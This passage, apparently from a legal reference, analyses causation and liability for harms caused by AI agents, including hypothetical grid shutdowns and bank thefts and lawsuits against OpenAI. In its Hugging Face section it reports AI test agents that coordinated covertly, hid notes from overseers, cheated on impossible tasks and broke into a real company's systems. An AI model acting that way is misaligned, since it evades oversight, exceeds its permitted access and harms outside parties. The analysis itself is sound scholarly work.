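In the earlier-shutdown case, if we hold fixed the fact that the attacker's command never cut off a live grid and remove the maintenance agent's command, the power stays on. The maintenance agent is therefore a cause. Removing the attacker's readiness changes nothing, whichever facts we hold fixed. The attacker also can't be part of a joint cause with the maintenance agent, because the maintenance agent passes the test alone and AC3 rules out sets with unnecessary members.

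The frozen scenario is strange because a ready attacker faces a live grid and somehow fails to shut it down. Halpern notes a similar oddity in a story about two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where the test imagines that an accurate throw misses. The model also has to include the frozen fact, because without it the two shutdown cases look identical and the attacker would share in causing the blackout. In practice, someone needs evidence of which command cut the power, such as a timestamp in the grid's log. Halpern compares this to showing which side a bullet entered from.

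In the double-shutdown case, removing one command doesn't prevent the blackout, because the other is still sent. Freezing the other command at its actual value doesn't change this. Removing both commands does prevent the blackout. The cause is therefore the pair, since the pair passes AC2 and neither command passes it alone.

In the seven-of-ten case, removing three agents leaves seven units of load, which is still enough for a crash, but removing four leaves only six. Any group of four agents is therefore a cause, and there are 210 such groups.

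| Case | But-for | NESS | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | the instruction and the agent's tendency | the instruction and the agent's tendency | the instruction and the agent's tendency, each alone |
| Double shutdown | neither command | each command | the two commands together |
| Earlier shutdown, dark at 3:30 | neither agent | the maintenance agent | the maintenance agent |
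| Seven of ten | no agent | each of the ten agents | any four agents |

### Where the verdicts differ

The disagreement over the double-shutdown and seven-of-ten cases is partly about whether to identify single causes or groups. NESS identifies single causes, which suits a victim who has to name a defendant, while the modified definition identifies groups, which is closer to what the court said about the 26 mills. Knowing that a group of four is the cause also helps anyone designing a limit on the shared system.

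Halpern has suggested that any member of a group cause can count as a cause. Each shutdown command and each of the ten agents would then be a cause, as under NESS. An older version of the definition gave the same result more directly, because it let the investigator change other facts as well as hold them fixed. Under that version, each voter in an 11–0 election is a cause of the result, and "degree of responsibility" measures how far each voter was from being decisive.

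Counting each member of a joint cause as a cause can include something that was never used, as Beckers shows with an example about a loaded gun. In an AI version, someone gives one agent a password to the power grid, and the agent never uses it. A second agent, which has its own password and is set to act only if the first does not try to, shuts the grid down. If the first agent had lacked a password and tried to act anyway, there would have been no blackout, because the first agent would have failed and the second would not have acted. Changing only one of these two facts would not have prevented it. The unused password is therefore part of a cause under the modified definition. NESS and CNESS both exclude it because the second agent's command was sufficient without it. Beckers prefers CNESS partly for this reason, and the difference could be important for a company that issued a password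 nobody used.

These formulas also can't distinguish a double shutdown from the following case. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, not knowing this, puts in an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison *or* there is an antidote, and both are true, so the formula is again B = X ∨ Y. Few people would say that the antidote saved him. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores comparisons that depend on something too far-fetched, such as a poisoning. The ranking also helps with omissions. If none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats a patient, it picks out the doctor assigned to him. But Halpern concedes that whoever controls the ranking can make almost any causal claim come out false.

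### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in supposedly isolated environments, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared service meant for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI was unaware of this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The causal analysis that follows is this reference's own, not a finding by any investigator or court.

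As in the theft case, people gave agents a goal, and the agents chose a means that those people didn't want, here a break-in. Running the test was plainly a but-for cause, but hardly anyone would call that the mistake. It is more useful to compare what happened with the same test run more carefully.

One candidate is the choice of tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) were practically impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*. Removing them might well have prevented the attack. This is not certain, because agents also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report.

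Another is the failure to react sooner. Shivam reports that agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May and had found a way onto the internet by the end of that month. OpenAI has acknowledged that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Whether an earlier response would have prevented the break-in depends on what OpenAI would have done. In early July it took the shared service offline and rebuilt it, and on July 8 the agents began passing messages through it in a new way. If OpenAI would have closed only one channel, the failure to close it looks like one of the commands in the double shutdown, because the agents had another route. If OpenAI would have stopped the runs until somebody understood what the agents were doing, the failure to stop them was very probably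 a but-for cause.

An ordinary agent's participation was probably not necessary for the attack. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted on the LessWrong forum under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, and the attack went ahead without it.

To see what NESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition would add, suppose that all participants contributed equally and that 100 would have been enough. Newsbeast gives the exact number of participants as 688. Under NESS, each of them would be a cause. Under the modified definition, any 589 of them together would be a cause, since 589 would have had to stay out to leave only 99.

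Real participants in an attack are not interchangeable, and some may add no load. An agent that joined but only repeated work others had finished may not have been a necessary member of any sufficient set. The figure of 700 is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of causes among the agents that took part in the attack itself.

A few agents mattered more. One founded the main message board, which more than 50 others found within hours. Another found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use, and another issued about 10% of the assignments on the board. The break-in would quite possibly have happened without the founder, since agents had been leaving messages for one another for weeks. In that case the founder resembles the maintenance agent that acted at 2:00. It was not a but-for cause, because a substitute would have appeared, but the attack ran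 through its board, so it counts as a cause under both NESS and the modified definition. The same is true of the agent that found the credentials, if another agent would have found them later.

Testing the agents one by one also hides what they shared. The 688 agents ran on very few underlying models, so their decisions were not independent, and a habit acquired in training would be present in every copy. Mint describes an earlier training run in which an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but was rewarded for copying a hidden original. If that reward helped produce the habit, a human decision about training may have been necessary for the harm even though no single agent was.

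To settle this, we would need to know not just how many agents took part but how many the break-in required, whether another agent would have started a board or found the credentials, and what the same models would have done with their normal safeguards on. OpenAI could test some of this by rerunning the evaluation in a properly sealed environment without the impossible tasks.

Less is documented about the human decisions than about the agents' behavior. Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the terms and limited the researchers to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents' own reasoning often swayed the output of the AI tools that helped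 with the analysis. The rewarded shortcut, the first notes in May and the decision to rebuild the shared service all came before that week. OpenAI's own report covers the longer period in less depth, and the decisions in question are OpenAI's.

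## Proximate cause and the foreseeability of AI behavior

The but-for and NESS tests both identify far more causes than any court would attach liability to. In the theft case, these causes include the bank's decision to offer online accounts, and neither test excludes the developer's first investors or the people who built the internet. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, quotes the torts scholars Prosser and Keeton, who wrote that "the consequences of an act go forward to eternity". The requirement of proximate cause limits which of those consequences a party can be held liable for.

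In 1989, a pump caught fire at a Texaco plant in Texas. Two hours later, after workers had put the fire out, an employee, Sue Allbritton, took a shortcut over a pipe rack and slipped on the wet surface. She sued the pump's manufacturer. The defective pump was a but-for cause of her fall, since without the fire there would have been no water, but the Texas Supreme Court held that it was too remote from her injury.

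The point where the law cuts off liability can look arbitrary. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a New York court held that liability for a spreading fire ended with the first building that burned, a rule that every other state has rejected. Judge Andrews, dissenting in a 1928 case, wrote that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point" and called this practical politics.

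### Foreseeability and the risk standard

Most courts use one of two tests for proximate cause. The foreseeability test limits liability to harm of a general kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. The risk standard, in section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, limits it to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning legally wrongful (quoted in *Scope of the Risk*, part of an online casebook on H2O).

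A harm can be foreseeable without being one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Abrams gives the example of someone who carelessly hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on another person's toe. The sore toe is foreseeable, because children drop heavy things, but handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone. In the theft case, suppose one of the strangers finds his account empty, drives to the bank to complain and crashes on the way. The missing check on transfers is a but-for cause of the crash, but the developer needed that check to prevent theft, not road accidents.

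In practice the difference is often small. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned both in *Paroline v. United States* (2014) as common ways to explain proximate cause. Iowa switched to the risk standard in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009), which overturned a ruling for the owners of a trampoline that the wind had blown onto a rural road, where a motorist crashed. Iowa State University's commentary *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts “Risk Standard” For Determining Proximate Cause* predicts that juries will decide much as before, because they still have to judge how foreseeable the risk was. A Colorado appeals court used both tests together, according to the Colorado Supreme Court (2024).

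Two British decisions from the 1960s are the standard examples of what a defendant has to foresee. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Hot metal from welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The shipping company could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge found that it could not have foreseen the oil burning on water, so the company was not liable for the fire. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won because a child burning himself on a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

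Under these cases, the type of harm has to be foreseeable, but the exact path to it does not. This rule is unclear because the outcome can depend on how the judges describe the type of harm. The boy in *Hughes* would have lost if the judges had described the harm as "injury by explosion", and the wharf's owners in *The Wagon Mound* would have won if the judges there had described it as "damage to a wharf by spilled oil".

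### How broadly to describe what the agent did

With AI agents, the level of description can decide nearly the whole case. All four descriptions here fit the same theft:

| Description of the harm | Would a careful developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The agent harms somebody | yes, but so would the maker of almost any product |
| An agent with a money goal and network access breaks the law | yes |
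| The agent takes money from strangers' accounts | very probably |
| The agent enters this bank by this route | no |

Adding a detail to the description of an event never makes the event more likely. A developer can therefore make almost any harm look unforeseeable by describing it in more detail, and a victim can make it look foreseeable by describing it more generally.

The agent with the risky setting stole in 4 of 1,000 test runs. Suppose customers run it 100,000 times, and that there are 200 banks with ten ways into each, all equally likely. The developer should expect about 400 thefts, but only 0.2 at any particular bank by any particular route. It could therefore truthfully tell each of the 400 victims that it had not expected that particular theft. A test that required the developer to foresee the exact path would clear it, even though it knew almost exactly how many thefts its product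 would commit.

*Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that foreseeability has no fixed meaning in the abstract. The concept has lasted because lawyers, judges and juries have developed conventions for recurring kinds of cases, some of which tell them how broadly to frame the question of what was foreseeable. Nobody has had time to develop such conventions for AI agents.

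The risk standard helps here because it defines the relevant risk by what made the conduct careless. If the developer should have included a check on transfers, the relevant risk is unauthorized transfers, and the bank and the route don't matter because the check would have covered them all. The standard helps less when the complaint is that nobody should have released the agent, because the risks that made the release careless could include nearly everything the agent can do.

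### Kowert's prediction and what has changed since

*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) considered these questions before today's kind of AI agents existed. In one hypothetical, a robot butler learns racism from its owner and attacks a delivery driver. Kowert expected courts to ask whether misuse was foreseeable, without requiring developers to have foreseen exactly how the software would respond. Kowert thought it unwise either to let developers escape liability because software that learns is too unpredictable, as some writers at the time expected, or to hold them liable for everything, as others did.

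Kowert relied on cases such as *Derdiarian v. Felix*. A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid. The worker sued the contractor for leaving the site poorly protected. The court ruled that the contractor could be liable even if it had not expected an accident to happen in exactly this way, and left foreseeability to a jury.

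Kowert also described a shift in how courts count risks. Under an older approach, the harm that occurred had to be serious or likely enough to make the conduct careless by itself. Under the newer approach, the harm need only be among the risks that together made the conduct careless. This could matter a lot for a general-purpose agent, which may pose fifty small dangers, none of which would alone justify delaying its release.

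A 2022 Georgia Supreme Court decision fits Kowert's prediction, although it didn't involve AI. A driver hit another car at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The trial court dismissed the claim against Snapchat, partly because the driver had broken the law and ignored a warning. The Georgia Supreme Court sent the case back and asked whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen an appreciable risk of "some harm", which is a broad description of the harm.

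The technology has changed more than the law has. Kowert assumed that a programmer loses control of the software after selling it. Developers now run many agents on their own computers, where they can watch for problems and change the model for every customer at once, so the range of harms they ought to foresee keeps growing after release. Yet Abungu (2026) still writes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts will "soon" have to rule on injuries caused by autonomous agents. He adds that courts have become more open to treating AI systems as products, and foreseeability plays a different role in product liability.

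### Abungu's proposal for judges and juries

In American negligence cases, a judge may consider foreseeability in deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and a jury may consider it again in deciding breach and proximate cause. Much of the argument about where it belongs comes from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard dislodged a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause.

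States still disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in the duty question. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it, but most states have kept it, and in states such as New York judges look closely at the particular facts. Abungu objects to judges doing this when an autonomous agent injures someone. In his example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that no one would have predicted this scheduling error, and the judge might dismiss the claim before a jury sees any evidence about how the developer built and tested the agent.

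He therefore wants a different level of description at each stage:

| Stage | Who decides | Description of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | judge | broad: any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction |
| Breach | jury | the range of harms the conduct risked, how likely and severe they were, and the available precautions |
| Proximate cause | jury | this kind of injury, to this victim, by this chain of events |

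Only the first row would change the law, and only for personal injury. Abungu's proposal excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help the strangers in the theft case. It might help the family of someone who died in a blackout.

Abungu mainly argues that developers choose to make agents hard to predict. They could use simpler models whose workings people can follow, but they prefer complex ones because those perform better. They also give agents a goal and let them work out the steps. He calls these abstraction choices, and thinks it unfair for developers to benefit from them and then cite the resulting unpredictability as a defense. He answers the objection that unpredictability is intrinsic to the technology by arguing that developers still chose to ignore known risks.

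The argument is sound, but partly for a different reason. A decision tree cannot do what a language model does, so for many tasks the developer's only real choice is whether to release an unpredictable agent or none. But a developer that knows it cannot predict its agent also knows that the agent may do harmful things nobody has listed. That is foresight at a broad level, which is all that Abungu requires at the duty stage.

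The opposing worry is that Abungu's test would make developers answerable for nearly every injury an agent causes, because misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover almost all the ways an agent could hurt someone. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom he discusses, object more generally to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that doing so burdens people unreasonably and does little for safety, because nobody can take precautions against what they can't foresee.

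Abungu replies that a duty is not liability, and that a careful developer can still win on breach or proximate cause. That is true of the final verdict, but under Abungu's approach a developer that would have won early has to pay for a long lawsuit or settle. Under the present rules in the stricter states, the burden falls instead on injured people who lose without ever seeing the developer's records. Since the developer has those records and the victim doesn't, Abungu's allocation seems better.

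Abungu's proposal has a bigger gap at proximate cause, which he leaves unchanged. He acknowledges that a claim can fail there because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer that can no longer argue to the judge that the chain of events was unforeseeable can therefore argue it to the jury instead. Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu discusses, would use the broad description at this stage too, and hold developers liable if the general risk was foreseeable even when the specific harm was not. Abungu trusts juries to be fair to both sides, which is plausible, but different juries could describe the same accident differently.

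### Catastrophes without a precedent

Suppose a group of AI agents shuts down the power grids of several countries, and people die. The developer argues that nobody could have foreseen this because nothing like it had happened before. Safety frameworks could be evidence that the harm was foreseeable, since leading developers publish them to list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to use. Public warnings could be evidence too. Abungu cites a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body that called for governance against a possible "loss of human control over autonomous agents".

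A developer that described a danger in its own framework will find it hard to claim that no reasonable developer could have foreseen it. The case against the developer is strongest when the framework called for a particular safeguard, the developer left it out, and the danger it was meant to prevent then occurred. The harm then results from the same risk that made the omission careless. Skipping safeguards against biological weapons would not make an attack on a power grid foreseeable in this way.

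A low probability does not settle the matter either. Courts weigh how likely a harm was together with how bad it would be, and Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, leaving it out is careless whenever the probability is above 1 in 10,000.

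The fire in Sydney Harbour led to a second case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), brought by the owners of ships it had damaged. The court in the 1961 case had found the fire unforeseeable, but this time the evidence was that a competent ship's engineer would have recognized a small risk of fire. The court found the fire foreseeable, and the shipping company lost because a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage when stopping the spill would cost nothing.

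Developers can reasonably reply that a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe is so general that it gives little guidance about what to guard against. Most of the many warnings about AI also describe things that will never happen, but after a disaster people will remember the one that came true. American courts try to avoid this hindsight by asking what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Developers can also argue that if victims' lawyers can use a safety framework as evidence, companies have a reason to write shorter ones.

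The last reply raises a real problem, but silence would protect a developer only partly, because courts also consider what it *should* have known, and outsiders' warnings are evidence of that. A specific entry in a framework, with a matching safeguard, seems good evidence of foreseeability, while a general warning in a newspaper seems poor evidence unless it names a particular kind of harm. Even where the harm was foreseeable, the victims have to prove that the developer was careless.

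Incidents are usually better evidence than warnings. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its agents have a habit that leads to break-ins in one test out of ten, and that without the habit a break-in would happen in one test out of 10,000. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is general:

| Break-ins so far | Probability that the agents have the habit | Chance of a break-in in the next test |
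|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0.1% |
| one | 91% | 9% |
| two | more than 99.9% | 10% |

One view is that the first incident of a given kind does the most to make similar harm foreseeable. On that view, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made it very hard for a developer running a similar test to say that an attack on a real company was unforeseeable. Later incidents of the same sort would mostly confirm what developers should have known already.

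The calculation assumes that the next test is like the last one. If the developer fixed the problem after the first break-in, another may be unlikely, even though everyone can now imagine it. Another developer's agents, trained differently, may never have had the tendency. The relevance of an incident to later cases also depends on how it is described. If the Hugging Face break-in is described as "agents attack a real company to do well on a hacking test", it is little evidence about whether a customer's agent will steal from a bank, but if it is described as "agents break the law to reach a goal", the theft is another example of the same behavior.

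### Tracing back from the injury

Scholars have long disagreed about whether proximate cause is about causation at all. According to Knobe and Shapiro's *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), legal realists regard it as a disguised judgment about who should be responsible. Abrams defends the older view that it is about which cause is nearer to the harm.

He defines nearness by comparing two causes on the same path. If C contributes to an injury only through what D does, D is nearer than C, whatever the distance in space or time. A court should start with the injury and work backward, rather than start with the wrongdoer and ask how far the consequences extend. It should stop at the first person who absorbs responsibility, meaning someone who would be fully liable if we considered only that person and the victim. People further back usually escape liability. If the nearer person did nothing wrong,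 responsibility passes through them and the court keeps tracing backward.

Abrams illustrates this with *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Willis picked it up and threw it away to protect himself, Ryal threw it on again, and it exploded in Scott's face. Ryal's throw was closest to the injury, followed by Willis's, but both men had an excuse, so responsibility was traced back to Shepherd and no further.

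In the theft case, the tracing starts with the missing money and first reaches the agent's transfers. Nobody can sue the agent, so it absorbs nothing. Behind the agent the path divides, because the theft needed both the user's instruction and the agent's tendency to steal, which came from the developer's work. Abrams calls this an interaction, and neither branch is nearer than the other. The outcome then depends on who was at fault:

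| User | Developer | Who absorbs responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| blameless | careless | the developer |
| careless | careless | both, according to fault |
| careless | careful | the user |
| blameless | careful | nobody |

We could also model the case as a single causal chain. The developer supplies the agent and the user sets it to work, as a shop sells a gun to a customer, so the user is closer to the theft. If the user was blameless, the result is the same, because responsibility passes through him to the developer. If he was careless, perhaps because he saw the agent open a stranger's account and did nothing, Abrams says responsibility might or might not be traced back to the developer. A careless developer could therefore escape liability under this model but pay a share of the damages under the other. Abrams considers this flexibility a strength.

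His main reason for starting with the nearest wrongdoer is that someone who freely does wrong is no less responsible because others helped make it possible. Otherwise each person's share would shrink with every earlier wrongdoer, until nobody owed much. He adds that liability for more distant causes is not an effective deterrent. The deterrence claim seems wrong for AI, where a single change by the developer could protect people from a million careless users.

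Tracing back doesn't remove the problem of description either. Whether the developer absorbs responsibility depends on whether it was careless, and that depends on the risks it should have foreseen. Abrams accepts that foreseeability has a place in the law. He also allows that when the nearer wrongdoer cannot pay, the more distant one could act as a guarantor, compensating the victim and recovering the money from the nearer one if possible. If a court held the careless user primarily liable, the strangers could then still collect from the developer, which matters because few users could repay the money their agents had taken.

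## When a later human act relieves the developer

Suppose the user in the theft case had told the agent to steal. The strangers sue the developer for leaving out the check on transfers, and the developer replies that the user is the thief. Lawyers call the user's decision an intervening act because it comes between the developer's conduct and the loss. If it also ends the developer's liability, they call it a superseding cause.

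In Hart and Honoré's classic account, a later human act replaces the earlier one as the cause of a harm if it is free, deliberate, informed and intended to cause that harm. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette into dry bracken. As the flames are dying out, somebody else pours gasoline on them, so the second person caused the fire. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames, the man with the cigarette would have caused it.

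In *Scott v. Shepherd*, Willis threw the firework away to protect himself, so his act was not free. A nurse who gives an injection without knowing that a murderer has filled the syringe with poison acts deliberately but is not informed. Hart and Honoré were writing about human beings, so they left open whether an AI agent's own choice could relieve the people behind it.

English criminal law applies the principle strictly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords cleared Kennedy of manslaughter because the man had freely chosen to inject the heroin, knowing what it was. The victim in *Burrage* also injected himself, but the U.S. Supreme Court decided that case on other grounds.

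### When the later act is the risk itself

Civil courts often hold the earlier party liable even when the later act was free, deliberate and informed. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay for the stolen property, because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door.

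Under the general rule in section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, when someone else's independent act also caused the harm, the earlier party is liable only for harms from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. This is the risk standard of section 29. The 1965 Restatement already had a similar rule for cases where the earlier conduct was careless because a crime was likely.

Without such a rule, a duty to guard against wrongdoers would be almost worthless. A security firm whose guards slept through a burglary could always avoid liability by blaming the burglar. Under the rule, the burglar is still liable too.

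Whether a later human act relieves the developer under Section 34 depends on why the developer's conduct was wrongful, and people can disagree about that. A shop that sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer isn't careless, so it isn't liable if he stabs someone. A dealer who sells a gun to a man who has just threatened his wife is careless because of what the man may do with it. A chatbot that answers an ordinary question is closer to the shop, and one that keeps helping after the user has revealed a plan to hurt someone is closer to the gun dealer. Section 34 therefore shifts much of the argument about misuse from causation to duty and breach, where the court has to decide what the developer should have done about users like the one who caused the harm.

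### Users who set out to harm others

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Several victims and relatives have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped him. One survivor, Reese Gourley, sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida's attorney general had brought a separate suit in June, and the accused man's criminal trial is set for June 2027 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

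In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it moved to dismiss three more, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has argued that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Plaintiffs then amended several complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

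If the gunman acted freely and knew what he was doing, Hart and Honoré's principle relieves OpenAI completely. Under section 34, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI's conduct was careless because of the risk that people would use ChatGPT to plan violence. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known about this particular plan does not settle that question, since the decorator was liable without knowing which thief would come or when.

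The argument about the duty to warn is stronger. American law does not usually require people to control or report others unless they have a special relationship with someone involved. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court found such a duty when a patient told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a woman whom the therapist could easily have identified. Florida courts are not bound by that decision, and a chatbot company handles far more conversations than a therapist does. The plaintiffs' better claim is probably about the help ChatGPT allegedly gave, since that claim does not depend on a duty to warn.

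The judge could end these suits by ruling that OpenAI owed no duty, that ChatGPT isn't a product or that the First Amendment protects its output. None of those rulings would decide whether the gunman's choice relieved the company of liability.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate's complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that enemies were trying to assassinate him and, finally, that his mother was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because Adams's estate was already suing over the same events in a California state court. Legal Newsline reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026.

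That ruling favored the estate, but the judge did not decide what caused the deaths. OpenAI had relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, under which a federal court may set a case aside when a similar one is pending in state court. Seeborg decided that the two suits were different enough for both to continue. One difference was that the chatbot might be found to have caused Soelberg's suicide but not Adams's death, or the reverse.

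If the allegations are true, Hart and Honoré's principle gives OpenAI much less protection here than in the Florida suits. A man who kills because he wrongly believes his mother is trying to kill him acts deliberately but is not informed. OpenAI's better argument would be about factual cause. The complaint itself describes Soelberg as "more than ready to believe" what the chatbot told him, so the company could argue that he would have reached the same beliefs alone. The estate denies this and alleges that the deaths would not have happened without his relationship with ChatGPT.

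### Users who harm themselves

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His father says that Adam was clearly suicidal for about 45 days and showed ChatGPT evidence of earlier attempts, and that ChatGPT coached him. He also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about 1,300 times in its conversations with Adam, who mentioned it 250 to 270 times, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

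OpenAI answered the parents' lawsuit in November 2025. It denied causing the death and argued that, if anything could be called a cause, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT was at least part of it. The company said its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred all users from getting around its safeguards. It added that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

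Courts have long treated suicide as a likely superseding cause, with exceptions. A California appeals court held in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) that a careless defendant is relieved of liability if the person understood the act and could have controlled it, but not if the defendant's carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse. This rule closely follows Hart and Honoré because it depends on how freely the person acted. A distressed 16-year-old seems a poor example of someone making a free and informed choice, although a jury would have to decide that on the evidence about Adam.

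The House of Lords went further in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999). Officers knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk but left a hatch in his cell door open, and he killed himself. The judges assumed that he was of sound mind and still held the police liable, because his suicide was exactly what the police had a duty to prevent. The court halved the damages to reflect his own part in the death.

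OpenAI can point out that the police had locked the prisoner in a cell, whereas Adam was not in its custody. It could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had advised. The parents answer that they object to what ChatGPT told their son as well as to its failure to get help. If a jury believes ChatGPT coached him, *Nally* is a weak precedent for the defense.

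The misuse defense is also weaker than it sounds. California juries are instructed that misuse of a product relieves its maker only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that forbids a use in its terms has already foreseen it. The 100 referrals to outside help are evidence of care, but also evidence that the danger was visible. OpenAI's best reply is that a company can foresee a misuse and fail to stop every instance without being careless, which is an argument about breach.

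The Raine suit is one of twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court has consolidated (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Eight of them appear in the motion that led to the consolidation, and five of those involve deaths. In four, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That choice of law is clever, because a ban on helping someone commit suicide would make no sense if the person's own decision always relieved the helper. However, the plaintiffs must show that the help was deliberate, which may be hard when no employee read the conversation.

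The Raines' suit was still pending in August 2026, and no court appears to have decided causation in any of these suits. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a Florida judge let most of a mother's claims over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any ruling on causation.

### People who were supposed to stop the system

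Suppose the grid operator had assigned an engineer to watch the maintenance agent, and she was reading her phone when the agent shut down the grid. Her failure to press the stop button was a but-for cause if she had time to press it and no attacker was waiting. The developer may argue that stopping the agent was her job.

She didn't want a blackout, so Hart and Honoré's principle does not relieve the developer. If she had seen the shutdown coming and let it happen because she wanted a blackout, her case would count as deliberate misuse.

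Under the 1965 Restatement, a person's failure to prevent harm threatened by someone else's carelessness was not a superseding cause unless the duty to prevent it had shifted to the person who failed to act. Assigning someone to watch a screen probably does not shift that duty. The case for a shift is stronger if a developer discovers a fault, tells the operator to switch the agent off until a fix arrives, and learns a year later that the operator ignored the message.

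Developers can also predict that supervisors will miss things. Suppose an agent asks a person to approve 100,000 commands, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the person catches 90% of the dangerous ones:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10

The developer should then expect ten dangerous commands to get through. If relying on the person as the only safeguard was careless, it was careless because of this risk, so under section 34 the developer remains liable for the harm those commands cause.

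The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reached a similar view of Elaine Herzberg's death. It named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but it also criticized Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that nearly always works. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury also blamed the driver, which reduced Tesla's liability but did not eliminate it.

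The case for relieving the developer is stronger when the supervisor had a clear alarm, enough time and real power to stop the system. Even then, if the developer was careless in building the agent, most courts would probably divide the liability between the developer and the supervisor.

### Three versions of one New York law

Legislators who write laws about catastrophic AI harm have to settle these questions in advance. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, went through three wordings in about a year.

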